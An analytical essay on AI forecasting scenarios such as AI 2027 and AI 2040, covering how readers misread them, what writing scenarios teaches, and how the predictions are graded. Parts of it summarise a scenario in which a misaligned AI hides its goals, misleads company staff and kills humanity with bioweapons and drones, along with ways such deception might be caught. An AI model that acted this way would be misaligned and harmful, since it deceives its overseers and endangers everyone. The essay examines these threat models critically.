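Plenty of people missed the signals. The Business Times' columnist describes AI 2027 as a report that superintelligent robots will annihilate mankind by 2030, and doesn't mention the ending in which mankind survives. The headline of Invezz's *Citrini research* (2026) says the S&P 500 is "to drop 38%" by June 2028, although the memo's disclaimer had appeared a day earlier, near the top of the page. The article itself says only that the economy "may be caught" in the kind of spiral the memo describes.

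Others read the same texts correctly. Newsquawk told traders that the memo did not describe Citrini Research's base case, the outcome Citrini considered most likely. Fortune (2026) called the scenario "fictional, hypothetical but scarily plausible", though the last two words somewhat weaken the label. The pseudonymous physicist knew five months before the clarifying note that 2027 wasn't the median for any of AI 2027's writers.

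These examples don't show how common each kind of reading was, because careful readers have little reason to write about theirs. They do suggest that people who needed the information for their work, such as traders and critics of the model, looked for the qualifications, and that headline writers left them out. In the experiments with "fact" and "fiction" labels, readers responded much the same to both, which gives some reason to doubt that a disclaimer alone has much effect. Those experiments didn't test the words "not a prediction", a modal year or a dashboard.

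Not every reader found the technical material persuasive. In the argument over the timelines model, one person said he had never put much weight on its calculations and had taken AI 2027 only as evidence of what some well-informed people believed, though he still thought the marketing had been somewhat misleading. Another replied that the writers had made their process clear enough, and that nobody should have expected a simple extrapolation to produce a date for AGI. Both spend a lot of time on AI forecasts, and neither could say how a vice president or a viewer of the video had understood the graphs.

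## Whether writing out the steps exposes hidden assumptions

A detailed AI scenario may teach its writers something even if it misleads its readers. Defenders of these scenarios say that writing out the steps reveals assumptions that would stay hidden in an abstract argument, and that publishing the steps lets other people find assumptions the writers missed. The evidence for the first claim is mostly the writers' own testimony. The second claim is easier to check because critics have published what they found.

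### One year at a time

In *Vignettes workshop*, Kokotajlo (2021) planned an event where people would write plausible histories of the future and then criticise the implausible parts of each other's work. If someone wrote that twenty nations had promised one another not to build AI agents, the others should ask why and how the nations would do this. That October, the think tank AI Impacts, which had already run two such workshops, set out its aims in *AI Vignettes Project* (2021).

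AI Impacts wanted to check that abstract views about AI had at least one plausible story behind them, especially claims that AI could cause extinction and proposals for making it safe. It also hoped a varied collection of stories would reduce bias in how people think about the future. Writers would draft a story, ask for comments on its realism, revise it, and repeat until "realism critiques subside".

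That stopping point shows only that the commenters have run out of objections. If a writer and all her commenters assume that governments can't keep track of AI chips, nobody will object to a story in which a government loses track of them.

Kokotajlo wrote *What 2026 looks like* for the workshop, one year at a time. In terms of the chain rule, this meant choosing each event for its probability given everything he had already written. He thought that most serious discussion of AI was too abstract, and that trying to write a concrete example can show you that something is more or less plausible than you believed. He also complained that most authors choose an ending and work backwards from it, whereas real events don't happen to prove a point. He quoted Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher who wanted someone to write down world GDP for every year until AI progress exploded. Shlegeris couldn't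 write a consistent story of this kind himself unless AI took off ridiculously fast.

In Jasmine Sun's interview *forecasts vs. fiction (ft. daniel kokotajlo)* (2025), Kokotajlo gave examples of what he had learned from writing scenarios. Going year by year made him wonder what chatbots would say when asked about their feelings. He guessed that companies would train them to give dull, approved answers, and that users would then demand more personality. While writing an unpublished scenario at OpenAI, he realised that companies a few months behind the leader would have a selfish reason to call for safety regulation. Both ideas are about how people would react to a development, which a chart of computing power can't show.

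Readers can also find mistakes this way. In 2021, Kokotajlo wrote that most Americans got their news from sites such as Twitter and Reddit. Katja Grace of AI Impacts pointed out that this was probably an exaggeration, because many people over forty rely on television and radio. He added her correction to the post. Where people get their news mattered to his forecast that AI-written propaganda would become powerful, because propaganda on social media can only influence people who see it. If he had written only that AI would make propaganda worse, she would have had no specific claim to correct.

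The benefit depends on how people do the exercise. Kokotajlo told Sun that some workshop participants wrote dated timelines, while others wrote ordinary fiction, such as a story about a day in 2035 when a woman talks to her AI husband. Writers who start in 2035 don't have to explain how the world got there.

### Testing a policy with a story

The AI Futures Project's 2025 essay *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* recommends testing a proposal by trying to write a plausible story in which it makes the world better, and repeatedly asking "what happens next, and is the world in equilibrium?"

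Asking the first half of the question shows what slogans leave out. Many people want America to beat China to AGI. The essay quotes the pseudonymous writer Gwern, who supposes that America wins by a year and that China then starts a crash programme. America could spend its year hacking Chinese AI projects, licensing the technology to China, or just enjoying faster growth. People who agree that America should win the race may disagree completely about what it should do next, and some may never have thought about it. Similarly, someone who wants to retrain office workers for manual jobs has to say how long those jobs would last once AI researchers started working on robots.

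The AI Futures Project uses "equilibrium" to mean that every actor has already done whatever best serves its interests, given what the others are doing and the limits on what it can do. Suppose two countries agree to stop training larger AI systems. A country gains 10 points if it cheats undetected, loses 20 if it is caught, and gets 0 if it keeps its promise. If the chance of discovery is 10%, cheating is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7 points on average, so a story in which both countries keep their promises isn't in equilibrium. To fix the story, the writer has to explain how the chance of discovery rises above one in three, which would make cheating worse than keeping the promise.

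One reader of the essay objected that leaders such as Donald Trump don't consistently follow their countries' interests. For example, an insult from Xi Jinping on television would barely alter either country's incentives, but it could change American policy a great deal. The AI Futures Project acknowledges in a footnote that actors may fail to pursue their interests, but says the writer should state the reason. Asking what is in each actor's interest can therefore remind a writer that a country might cheat, but it won't help her predict what an impulsive president will do.

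The result of the test also depends on the scenario. The AI Futures Project tests a law that makes AI developers pay for the harm they cause. At the decision point in AI 2027, OpenBrain has a Chinese rival two months behind and doubts that its own AI is safe, and the threat of a lawsuit does nothing to solve that problem. But the group accepts that such a law could work well if the main danger is criminals misusing AI, because the courts could still enforce it. So a policy's failure in AI 2027 will matter only to people who think the real world might resemble that scenario.

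Scenario scrutiny also gives up a protection Kokotajlo claimed for his method in 2021, because a writer who must produce a story in which her policy works has chosen the ending in advance. She can still learn from how much she has to distort the rest of the story to reach that ending, and the essay recommends checking this for small policies in particular. But she judges for herself how much distortion is too much.

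### The pause that needed an earlier start

While writing what became AI 2040, the AI Futures Project wanted the American and Chinese governments in the story to agree to a pause before either had a superhuman coder. The team then realised that a robust agreement would be much harder without technology to verify it, and that much of this technology didn't exist. So they added an "Operation Warp Speed for Verification", named after the American programme to develop Covid vaccines, to an earlier part of the story. They say this changed their policy priorities as well as the plot.

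Anyone who had worked on nuclear arms control already knew that a treaty needs inspections. The scenario was useful because its dates showed when work on verification had to begin. If the equipment takes two years to develop and the treaty begins in 2030, development has to start by 2028. An author can recommend both a treaty and verification research in a policy paper without noticing that the research has to begin years before the treaty.

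The finished plan contains a second calculation of this kind. According to Astral Codex Ten, the team estimates that inspectors could trace 98.5% of existing AI chips, because there are customer records and large data centres are hard to hide. If China secretly used the other 1.5% to train the most dangerous AI it could, the team calculates that it would need more than a decade to set off an intelligence explosion. This gives the slowdown a rough deadline, which is one reason the plan doesn't recommend just waiting fifty years. A critic who thinks inspectors would miss 10% of the chips can ask how much sooner the deadline would come.

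Still, writers can repair a plot without learning anything. A novelist who notices that her hero can't reach Paris by noon can just put him on an earlier train. A writer can add a crash programme to a scenario in a paragraph, but a real one needs engineers, money and a willing government, and the engineers may fail. The team learned that their plan needed the technology, but they couldn't learn from the story whether anyone would be able to build it in time. Alexander thinks it would take one to two years, and he has recommended grants to organisations working on it. So the change to the plot had some effect outside the story, which is a better sign of learning than a smoother plot.

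Other edits are harder to interpret. Kokotajlo told Sun he thought that in an early draft of AI 2027, SB 1047, a Californian AI safety bill, became law. The bill didn't become law, and the published version has no meaningful regulation of AI. If the writers could make that change without altering what OpenBrain did next, either the law was an incidental detail or they had never worked out what difference it would make. Readers can't tell which from the finished story.

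### The ending they couldn't write

The AI 2027 team also learned from failing to write a good ending with a longer slowdown. Lifland told AXRP that they couldn't find realistic geopolitical assumptions that would give OpenBrain enough time, a result he considers valuable. He said all the authors would agree that even in the good ending they published, the people in charge could not be very confident of success.

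This example supports the defence better than the crash programme does, because the writers did not get the ending they wanted. If they had been willing to accept any fix, they could have written that China agreed to a two-year pause. But their failure could have at least three causes. Perhaps there is no realistic way to gain that much time. Perhaps there is one, but not from the situation they had already set up, with China a few months behind and the decision left until the last moment. Or perhaps there is one that they didn't think of.

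The more likely a team was to find a realistic good ending if one exists, the more its failure should change your mind. Suppose you think there is a 50% chance that such an ending exists, and that a team like this one would find it 60% of the time. After the team fails, your estimate should fall to 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.5), or about 29%. If you think the team would find it only 20% of the time, your estimate should fall only to 44%. A failure by a second, independent team with a 60% chance of finding it would lower the 29% to 14%. If the second team shared all of the first team's premises, its failure would lower your estimate much less.

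Few other teams have tried to write a detailed scenario. Kokotajlo said that the contest for rival scenarios attracted about fifteen entries, most of them poor. That could mean that good alternatives are hard to write, or that few capable people wanted to spend weeks on one.

AI 2040, which comes from much the same group, offers some evidence for the second explanation. Its slowdown lasts about a decade, and it assumes a wise American government that acts before the intelligence explosion and can inspect Chinese data centres. The group could write a longer slowdown once it adopted these premises, so its earlier failure to do so probably reflected the limits on what people could still do at the last minute. That failure doesn't show that a long slowdown is impossible, although it may well be impossible without the wise government.

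### What the writers admit

In its essay on scenario scrutiny, the AI Futures Project warns that its own method can produce "illusory confidence", in which a writer becomes surer of her views because she has made them concrete, while remaining confused about the parts she glossed over. It says that perhaps the biggest risk is focusing too much on one scenario. In a footnote, it adds that the simulation heuristic may lead a writer to overrate her own scenario.

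The group answers that scenario scrutiny still reduces confusion more than abstract argument does, and that outside reviewers can point out the confusion that remains. It offers no evidence for the first claim, which would be hard to test. A researcher could ask some people to write a scenario for a policy and others to write an ordinary argument for it, then have independent reviewers count the serious problems each group noticed. The researcher should also ask the writers how confident they were before and after. If the scenario writers noticed twice as many problems but also became more confident, the exercise would have improved their plans and made them worse at judging how good those plans were.

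In 2021 Kokotajlo wrote that at numerous points what he had written seemed implausible, but he couldn't think of anything better and needed to move on. Hidden assumptions are most likely where an author glosses over a problem like this. The author knows where these places are while writing, but readers of the finished scenario can't distinguish them from the rest. A writer could mark them, perhaps with a note saying that three versions were tried and none was believable. This would make the scenario somewhat less dramatic, but it would show critics where to start.

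### Who would build the defences?

In the race ending of AI 2027, the AI quietly infects almost everyone with biological weapons, sets them off with a chemical spray, and sends drones to kill the survivors. In *My response to AI 2027*, Vitalik Buterin (2025), a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, objects that the leading AI gains godlike powers while everyone else's defences stay roughly where they are. Yet the panel beside the story lists cures for cancer and ageing by 2029. Buterin argues that a world with that much medical technology should also be much better at stopping a plague.

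Buterin suggests that better air filtering might cut the spread of an airborne disease by a factor of 4, prompt warnings to infected people by a factor of 3, and a simple boost to the immune system by a factor of 1.5. Together these would cut it by a factor of 4 × 3 × 1.5 = 18. Someone with measles infects roughly 12 to 18 others when nobody is immune, so this would be enough to stop measles from spreading. His figures are guesses, and the measures may overlap, since a person who is already in quarantine gets less benefit from clean air in offices. But his argument doesn't require humanity to win outright, because a good chance that the attack would partly fail might deter an AI that was already powerful and had a lot to lose.

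The ending also depends on physical assumptions. The spray has to reach fishing villages as well as cities before people understand what is happening, and somebody has to make and move it without arousing suspicion. An AI with millions of robots might manage this. Even if it couldn't, it might choose another weapon, so a flaw in the spray would make the ending wrong as written but wouldn't mean that humanity was safe.

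Buterin's objection is more general, because better defences could also work against other attacks. He says his optimism depends on three conditions. The leading AI must not control everyone who provides physical security, be able to disable other people's defences by hacking them, or have persuaded the public that defence is unnecessary. He thinks each condition can be met. For example, people could have their own loyal AI systems that warn them when a more powerful system is manipulating them.

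Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, replied that in the race ending nobody has learned how to make an AI loyal to anyone. The companies that might build the defences would depend on misaligned AI systems, or would have lost out to companies that did. An AI could also fund many impressive defensive projects while neglecting the few that would stop it. He conceded that a real attack would probably be messier than the one in the story, and said the writers had been under pressure to keep it simple and short.

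This exchange uncovered an assumption that AI 2027's outcome depends on, though it differs slightly from the one Buterin had named. The scenario requires every AI capable of building good defences to be on the same side, even if defensive technology keeps improving. Buterin's filters and sensors might work if one company within a few months of the leader had a trustworthy AI, but if no such company did, they might never get built properly, however advanced the science was.

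Even then, the AI would have to hide what it was doing. The researcher Tom Davidson suggested that OpenBrain's employees could ask their AI for the fifty most promising defensive projects and ask human experts for a separate list. If the experts proposed an excellent project that the AI had left out, the employees would have reason to suspect the AI. Kokotajlo compared the employees to the public today, who dislike the idea of OpenAI gaining unaccountable power but can't agree on which of its decisions are suspicious. Lukas Finnveden, another participant, thought the employees would be in a stronger position if all of them insisted on the projects. Kokotajlo accepted this, but said he had imagined a company where the leaders trusted the AI and only a few employees were afraid of it.

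The discussion started with air filters and led to a question about office politics, which is roughly what defenders of detail hope will happen. Buterin found the inconsistency by comparing the plot with the dates in the side panel. He couldn't have found it in a bare claim that superintelligence might kill everyone. The discussion showed what someone would have to believe to accept the ending, but it didn't settle how likely that assumption is.

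### What AI 2040 assumes

AI 2040 has more assumptions to find because it recommends some events and predicts others. In the story, the American and Chinese governments put almost all AI chips in data centres that each side can inspect. They let AI improve up to a shared limit, which they raise together until they pause in the mid-2030s, when AI systems are about as capable as the best human experts. Around 2040 they give AI systems final control over matters such as nuclear weapons. Meanwhile, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the economy roughly doubles every year and only 8% of Americans have paid work by the mid-2030s.

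The AI Futures Project employed a part-time consultant to criticise drafts of the plan and publish any remaining objections when it came out. One objection was that readers can't tell which events the writers want and which they merely consider realistic. For example, the transfer of power in 2040 might be the best future they can imagine, or the best they think politicians would accept. The consultant would prefer a much slower transfer, since people in the story only begin to trust AI systems in 2039. The consultant had also advised the team to remove every date after the treaty, because nobody can know how quickly alignment research will go or what citizens will vote for.

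Alexander's account supports this criticism. He says on Astral Codex Ten that an intelligence explosion follows soon after the transfer "just for narrative flow". He thinks that if the AI systems said they needed until 2100 to be sure superintelligence was safe, people should give them that long. So the date for superintelligence could move by sixty years without changing the plan, even though the AI Futures Project says the title refers to that date. People who know only the title will probably think the year is part of the recommendation. Here the detail hid the writers' view, which became clearer only through an outside critic and a contributor's blog post.

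The consultant also questioned the assumption that America and China will race unless a treaty stops them. AI might frighten both governments for domestic reasons long before superintelligence. Republicans and Democrats would each fear that the other side would use it against them, and the Chinese Communist Party would worry about its control over the population. Both countries might then slow down without a treaty, or at least regulate AI at home first. The AI Futures Project could reply that it is safer to plan for distrust, because a treaty that works between enemies will also work between countries that only dislike each other. This is true of the inspections but less true of the publicity, since people who keep hearing that a race is inevitable may be more inclined to start one.

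A reader who commented on the AI Futures Project's announcement found a different gap. The plan leaves AI in the hands of private companies, although voters in the story are alarmed about AI and presidential candidates compete to offer dramatic solutions. The reader asked why no candidate promises to nationalise the companies. This question applies the group's own equilibrium test, because politicians in the story have an obvious opportunity that none of them takes. The writers could answer that the story stipulates that America makes only good choices, and that nationalisation would be a bad one. But then the plan depends on politicians resisting a popular idea, which is an important assumption to state.

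Assuming wise leaders also makes the plan hard to judge by the usual test of whether leaders would act this way. If a critic says that no American president would do this, the writers can agree, because they are describing what a president should do. But a recommendation is less useful if almost nobody will follow it. Kokotajlo evidently thinks the probability matters, since Lawfare reports that he soon changed his estimate of how likely policymakers are to adopt the plan.

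### One absurd premise

The economic commentator James Pethokoukis (2026) suggests a harsher standard in *Superintelligence soon*. Courts have a principle that a jury may disregard everything a witness says if he lied about one important fact. Similarly, Pethokoukis suggests that if a key premise of a scenario is plainly absurd, readers may treat the whole scenario as absurd. That is roughly his reaction to AI 2040. He thinks its economic argument is weak even if readers accept its technological one.

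A jury may doubt everything a witness says after catching him in one lie, because he may be lying about other things too and the jury often has no other way to check. Scenario writers who make a bad assumption about economic growth haven't lied, and readers can check their other claims separately. The bad assumption is still some evidence of poor judgment. If the writers have misunderstood how economies grow, readers have reason to trust them less on wages and prices, and perhaps a little less on everything else. But there is little reason to trust them less on how many chips a factory can produce, since they could get that right without knowing any economics.

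Pethokoukis limits his rule to "key" premises, so the question is again which conclusions depend on the premise. The growth assumption matters much more to the claim that people would accept the plan than to the claim that inspections would work. If AI systems as capable as the best human experts raised growth to 10% a year instead of 100%, inspectors could still count chips, and the two governments could still limit the size of training runs. But Alexander's political case for the plan is that AI will create a surplus large enough to satisfy everyone, including people who hate the idea of slowing down. Much of that case would disappear if growth were only 10%.

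Economists can also question specific figures more precisely than a promise of "shared prosperity". In Alexander's summary, a payment to every citizen rises from $25,000 a year in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035, which is 64 times as much. An economy that doubles every year grows only fourfold in two years. The difference needn't be a mistake, because the plan ties the payment to the production of computing power and adjusts the amounts for a steep fall in prices. But a reader can ask whether those two choices explain the remaining factor of 16.

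### Asking critics for a story

Kokotajlo often answers critics by inviting them to write their own scenario. In 2021 he said that anyone who later held his errors against him should produce an equally detailed story they had written that year, and that he would "bow deeply in respect" if it was more accurate. He asked Buterin for about three to five pages showing who develops the defences, where the story departs from AI 2027, and how humanity is still in charge in 2035. He predicted that Buterin would struggle when he had to say who builds the protective AI systems and when.

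Some people think it is unfair to ask critics to write their own scenarios, because there are quicker ways to show that one part of a story is wrong and the extra work may put critics off. One of Kokotajlo's defenders compared him to someone who redecorates a neglected common room while everyone else stands around complaining, and said he has earned the right to ask the others to paint a wall. An opponent replied that if he has filled the room with plants, a person who is allergic to them can say so without having decorated anything.

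Whether it is fair to ask critics to write out their own version depends on what they have claimed. Buterin had said that defence could work, which is a claim about how events might go, so it was reasonable to ask him for the steps. It would also be reasonable to ask anyone who says there is a better plan than AI 2040 to describe it. Alexander wants people to use the plan this way, as a minimum that any politician's alternative should have to beat. But a critic who has found that two dates in a scenario contradict each other has no obligation to write another scenario. Neither does a critic who thinks the future is too uncertain for scenarios to be worth much, since she would have to write something she doesn't believe in.

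The challenge from 2021 is the least reasonable version. Hardly anyone had written a detailed scenario that year, so hardly anyone could meet it, however good their objections were. It would be a good way to compare two forecasters, but a forecast can be wrong even if nobody else made a better one. Kokotajlo also estimates that *What 2026 looks like* took him about two months working half-time, and that *AI 2027* took about five people more than half a year. A scenario would face very little criticism if critics first had to spend that long writing their own.

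Some people have accepted the invitation anyway. *A Medium Scenario* (2025) describes a future in which AI has large effects but falls short of superintelligence, a kind of future that AI 2027's two endings leave out. *My AI Predictions for 2027* instead lists what will and won't have happened by the end of that year, including that AI will not have fully automated AI research. A list like this takes an afternoon to write and commits the writer to definite predictions, but it can't show whether the writer's view of the future is consistent from one year to the next.

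## Whether detail makes a scenario testable

Defenders of detailed scenarios can accept the conjunction rule and count it in their favour. The philosopher of science Karl Popper argued that the more information a statement gives about the world, the less probable it is, because there are more ways for it to be false. In one of his examples, "It will rain on Friday and be fine on Saturday" gives more information than "It will rain on Friday", so it is less probable. It is also easier to refute, since a wet Saturday would refute it but not the shorter forecast. Popper wanted scientists to make bold statements and try hard to refute them, rather than look for statements that are likely to be true.

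On this view, the detail that makes AI 2027 testable also makes it improbable, which is Marcus's objection to it. Kokotajlo and colleagues argue similarly on their front page that concrete predictions let people work out years later who was right.

Popper's point about content and probability stands, though he might have been reluctant to apply it to AI 2027, which forecasts discoveries and their consequences. In *The Poverty of Historicism* he argued that the course of history depends heavily on what people discover, and that nobody can predict those discoveries by scientific methods.

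### What a failed prediction refutes

If a story consists of A, B and C and turns out to be false, we can infer from that alone only that at least one of the three is false. This hardly matters for visible events, because anyone can see which one didn't happen, but it matters more for the assumptions behind them. If AI systems score lower on a programming test than a scenario predicted, AI may be improving more slowly than the scenario assumed, companies may have put their effort elsewhere, or the test may be faulty. The physicist Pierre Duhem made this point about laboratory experiments more than a century ago.

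A detail can also be easy to refute but useless as a test. If China builds its AI zone somewhere other than Tianwan, the writers can reasonably keep all their general claims. The details worth testing are therefore the ones those claims depend on, especially those that people with a different view of AI expect to prove false.

### Which claims anyone can check

The table sorts a small sample of AI 2027's claims.

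| How checkable | Examples |
|---|---|
| Dated and measurable | AI systems score 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, by mid-2025. The leading AI company is worth $500 billion in June 2025 and $1 trillion in April 2026. |
| Vague | In mid-2025, coding and research agents are "beginning to transform their professions". Many companies find ways to use agents, though the agents are unreliable. |
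| Checkable only after the decisive events | An AI that seems honest is hiding goals of its own. Once it has enough robots, it kills everyone. |

Vague predictions tend to be graded as accurate. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) judged the claim about agents transforming a profession fairly accurate, citing Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which was earning more than $500 million a year by September 2025. That seems fair, but AI 2027 sets no revenue threshold for this claim, so a much smaller figure might have received the same grade. They also graded as correct a passage about the written rules that companies train their AI systems to follow, while admitting that it was already true when they published it.

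Even a carefully worded claim can be hard to settle. AI 2027 predicted that by late 2025 AI systems in ordinary use would no longer behave as badly as in 2023 and 2024, when a Google chatbot told a user to die. A footnote limited the prediction to behaviour that users hadn't encouraged. In 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler", but users had partly encouraged it, so Lifland and Kokotajlo called the incident only a potential counterexample.

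The last row of the table contains the claims that matter most to AI 2027's endings. A commenter on *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* wrote that the writers were grading benchmarks and revenue rigorously, but nobody could grade a claim that an AI is aligned until something went badly wrong. This is slightly too strong, because catching an AI lying in an experiment provides some evidence in advance. But an AI that hid its goals well enough would pass the same experiments as an honest one.

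Secrecy can also make a dated prediction hard to check. In the story, OpenBrain's model weights are stolen in early 2027, but a real company might not announce such a theft, or even notice it.

### How the writers scored 2025

For each measurable prediction, Lifland and Kokotajlo calculated a pace of progress. A pace of 100% means events are moving as fast as in AI 2027, and 50% means half as fast. Their overall figure for 2025, published in February 2026, was about 65%. In July they gave a preliminary estimate of about 75%, based on newer data.

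| Measure | In AI 2027 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue, late 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company valued at $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading US company's lead over its rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

The score on SWE-bench Verified was the biggest surprise. It rose by 2.5 percentage points from its starting value of 72%, but it would have had to rise by 13 to match the scenario.

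The overall figure depends heavily on how one combines the predictions. Seven of the 15 were about computing power. The average of all 15 gives a pace of 75%, and the median is 84%. Lifland and Kokotajlo thought that weighting every prediction equally gave computing power too much influence, since most of their uncertainty is about how capable an AI a given amount of computing power will produce. They grouped the predictions into categories before combining them, which gave between 58% and 66%. Their reason is good, and they chose the less flattering result, but someone else could use the same predictions to defend anything from 58% to 84%.

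The grade also depends on which prediction one uses. Progress on METR's time horizon, the length of programming task that AI systems can complete, was at 104% of the pace predicted by a central run of the team's 2025 model, but at 66% of the pace shown in the faulty chart that the pseudonymous physicist had criticised. Readers had seen the chart, though the writers may be right that the model run better represents what they believed.

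An outside check, *Checking in on AI-2027*, found that every prediction for August 2025 had essentially come true by the end of September, and described the scenario as roughly a month ahead of reality. The scenario was published in April, only about five months before the end of August, so a one-month delay means that progress ran at about 83% of the predicted pace. That is still closer to the forecast than 65%. The check also described these predictions as the easiest to verify.

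In AI 2027, the takeoff from fully automated coding to superintelligence fills 2027. At 65% of the scenario's pace, it would last from late 2027 to mid-2029. At 75%, by the same arithmetic, it would last from about August 2027 to the end of 2028. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo moved the 65% estimate to between mid-2028 and mid-2030 because they expected growth in computing power and research staff to slow.

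### The dispute over 17%

The grade for uplift, meaning how much AI speeds up the work of improving AI software, was 17%, far lower than the rest. The blog Second Thoughts argued that uplift was the most important part of the forecast, and that the 65% mostly reflected things like benchmark scores and data centres. This is a strong objection, because the whole plot from 2027 onward depends on AI speeding up AI research.

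Kokotajlo and Lifland both replied. Kokotajlo said that they had overestimated uplift at the start of the story, and that it had since grown about as fast as they expected, but from a lower level. In a comment for the AI Futures Project (2026), one of the writers attributed the revision to a METR study, published after AI 2027, in which AI tools slowed programmers down.

An invented example shows how this could produce such a low grade. Suppose the writers thought that AI made research 1.3 times as fast in April 2025 and predicted 1.6 times by the end of the year, a rise of 0.3. They later learn that the true figures were 1.05 in April and 1.35 at the end of the year. The rise was 0.3, as they predicted. But if they compare 1.35 with their original estimate of 1.3, they find a rise of only 0.05, or 17% of what they predicted.

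Lifland described the figure differently, saying progress was "17% slower" than predicted. Taken literally, that means 83% of the predicted pace, which is hard to reconcile with his remark in the same comment that the number is "so low". He presumably meant 17% of the predicted pace. Two of the writers described one of their own grades in ways that differ by a factor of almost five, so other readers will struggle to know what it means.

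The explanation only partly answers the objection. A company whose researchers work 1.35 times as fast is further from automating its research than one whose researchers work 1.6 times as fast, even if both figures are rising equally quickly. Uplift is also among the hardest quantities to measure in AI 2027, though it is the most important measurable one. Nobody can observe it directly, so this grade compares one educated guess with another.

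### Grading the 2021 scenario

Kokotajlo's earlier scenario, *What 2026 looks like*, has had more time to prove right or wrong. Collier (2026), in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, went through it with him year by year. Kokotajlo had correctly predicted training runs costing more than $100 million, a fight between America and China over chip exports (though he dated it two years too late), AI systems that work for longer before answering, and the arrival of AI assistants in 2026. He had also predicted that hundreds of millions of people would talk regularly to chatbots by 2026, and he said that billions already did.

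He got other things wrong. He expected the chip shortage to ease in 2024, but it got worse. He also expected companies to build agents by training language models on games such as Diplomacy, which they did not do. His largest error was predicting that AI would make propaganda so effective that rival political groups would retreat to separate versions of the internet.

The author therefore graded his own predictions, helped by an interviewer who introduced them as "frighteningly accurate" but did press him on the failures. Alexander wrote on Astral Codex Ten that someone who didn't know the essay's date could take it for a garbled but basically reasonable history, though he was introducing a sequel he had helped to write. In a stricter test, neutral judges would see a list of the essay's claims mixed with plausible false ones and say which had happened.

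Some of the claims were too vague for anyone to judge. Kokotajlo said that his predictions about chip factories were not quantitative enough to show how wrong he had been. He also said that propaganda might be having as large an effect as he had predicted without anyone noticing, but concluded that he was probably just wrong.

Still, the essay's predictions held up well. Hardly anyone else wrote a detailed scenario in 2021, so it can't have been singled out as the luckiest of hundreds. Kokotajlo admits to some luck with the exact years, but luck doesn't explain why he foresaw so many separate developments.

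### How much an accurate opening should persuade

A correct prediction supports a view only if other views made it less likely. Suppose a reader gives a 20% chance to a fast-takeoff view, on which AI soon automates its own research and then becomes superintelligent within a year or so. She gives the other 80% to a gradual view. The fast view gave AI 2027's early chapters a 70% chance of being broadly right, and the gradual view gave them 50%. Once they turn out to be broadly right, her probability for the fast view should be:

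0.2 × 0.7 / (0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.5) = 0.14 / 0.54, or about 26%

So a year of successful predictions moves her only from 20% to 26%, because someone with a gradual view would also expect better agents, more data centres and higher revenue. If the early chapters had been only 10% likely under the gradual view, the same success would have moved her to 64%.

The probability of the exact story rises by a larger factor than the probability of the fast view. If the story can only happen on the fast view, its probability rises by a factor of 1 / 0.54, or about 1.85, because the chapters that have already happened are no longer uncertain. But a probability of 1 in 10,000 would still rise to only about 1 in 5,400.

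The later chapters also need different knowledge from the early ones, which mostly extend trends. One reader of Second Thoughts complained that AI 2027 is really two stories, one in which things go on fairly normally until early 2027 and another in which AI leaps from doing well on benchmarks to doing most office work. The accuracy of the first story doesn't show that the leap will happen, and might even be slight evidence against it for someone who thinks steady trends usually continue.

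The blog Second Thoughts originally said that the predictions of the fast and gradual views don't diverge until very capable AI arrives. Lifland objected that, taken literally, this meant no evidence could distinguish the views before then, and the blog changed the sentence to say that they don't diverge "much". Lifland expects useful evidence earlier but worries that people will ignore it because none of it will be conclusive.

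### The forecast of November 2026

Some evidence of this sort appeared in November 2026. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), four METR researchers who had spent 11 weeks at Anthropic estimated that the company was making AI progress about twice as fast as it used to, though they wouldn't have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times. They guessed that about 80% of the current acceleration was due to AI.

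Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, concluded that AI was speeding up progress to 1.7 times what it would be without AI, five months ahead of AI 2027. They all now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. By this they mean an AI so good that a company would rather have it and no human researchers than the world's best human researchers and no AI. They put the chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028 at 35% to 65%.

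The group had revised its forecasts in both directions before this. Its expected dates got later during 2025. In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Kokotajlo still gave only a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029, and his model gave less than a 4% chance of an acceleration as large as the one the group inferred in November. The group treated this mismatch as a failure of the model and began looking for the cause. Popper recommended revising a forecast when it fails, though frequent revisions make it harder to say which forecast to grade.

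An outcome that was unlikely under both views can still be strong evidence. If this acceleration had a 4% chance under the fast view and a 1% chance under the gradual view, it should move the reader in the earlier example from 26% to about 58%, far more than all the early chapters did. That assumes the acceleration is real and that AI caused it. If the gradual view could explain METR's findings almost as easily, they should hardly move her.

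Even when a prediction is precise and dated, outsiders may be unable to check properly whether it came true, and may have to take the word of a company or of the researchers it gives access to. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the researchers had found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

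Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, suggests that part of the speed-up may also have come from Anthropic giving its researchers much more computing power for experiments. If that computing power had grown at twice its usual rate, one model implies that progress would be 1.24 times as fast with no extra help from AI. He also doubts an informal poll in which Anthropic's staff reported working 12 times as fast with AI. OpenAI's researchers said they would give up 40% of their colleagues to keep the latest AI instead of an older model. By his calculation, that implies a speed-up of only about 1.3 times.

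His most important objection applies even if METR is right. People who expect a long wait for superintelligence often agree that AI will automate AI research, but they doubt that an AI that excels at research will soon excel at everything else, partly because data from other fields is slow to collect. METR's report doesn't address this doubt, because it tests an important step in the middle of AI 2027 but not the one after it.

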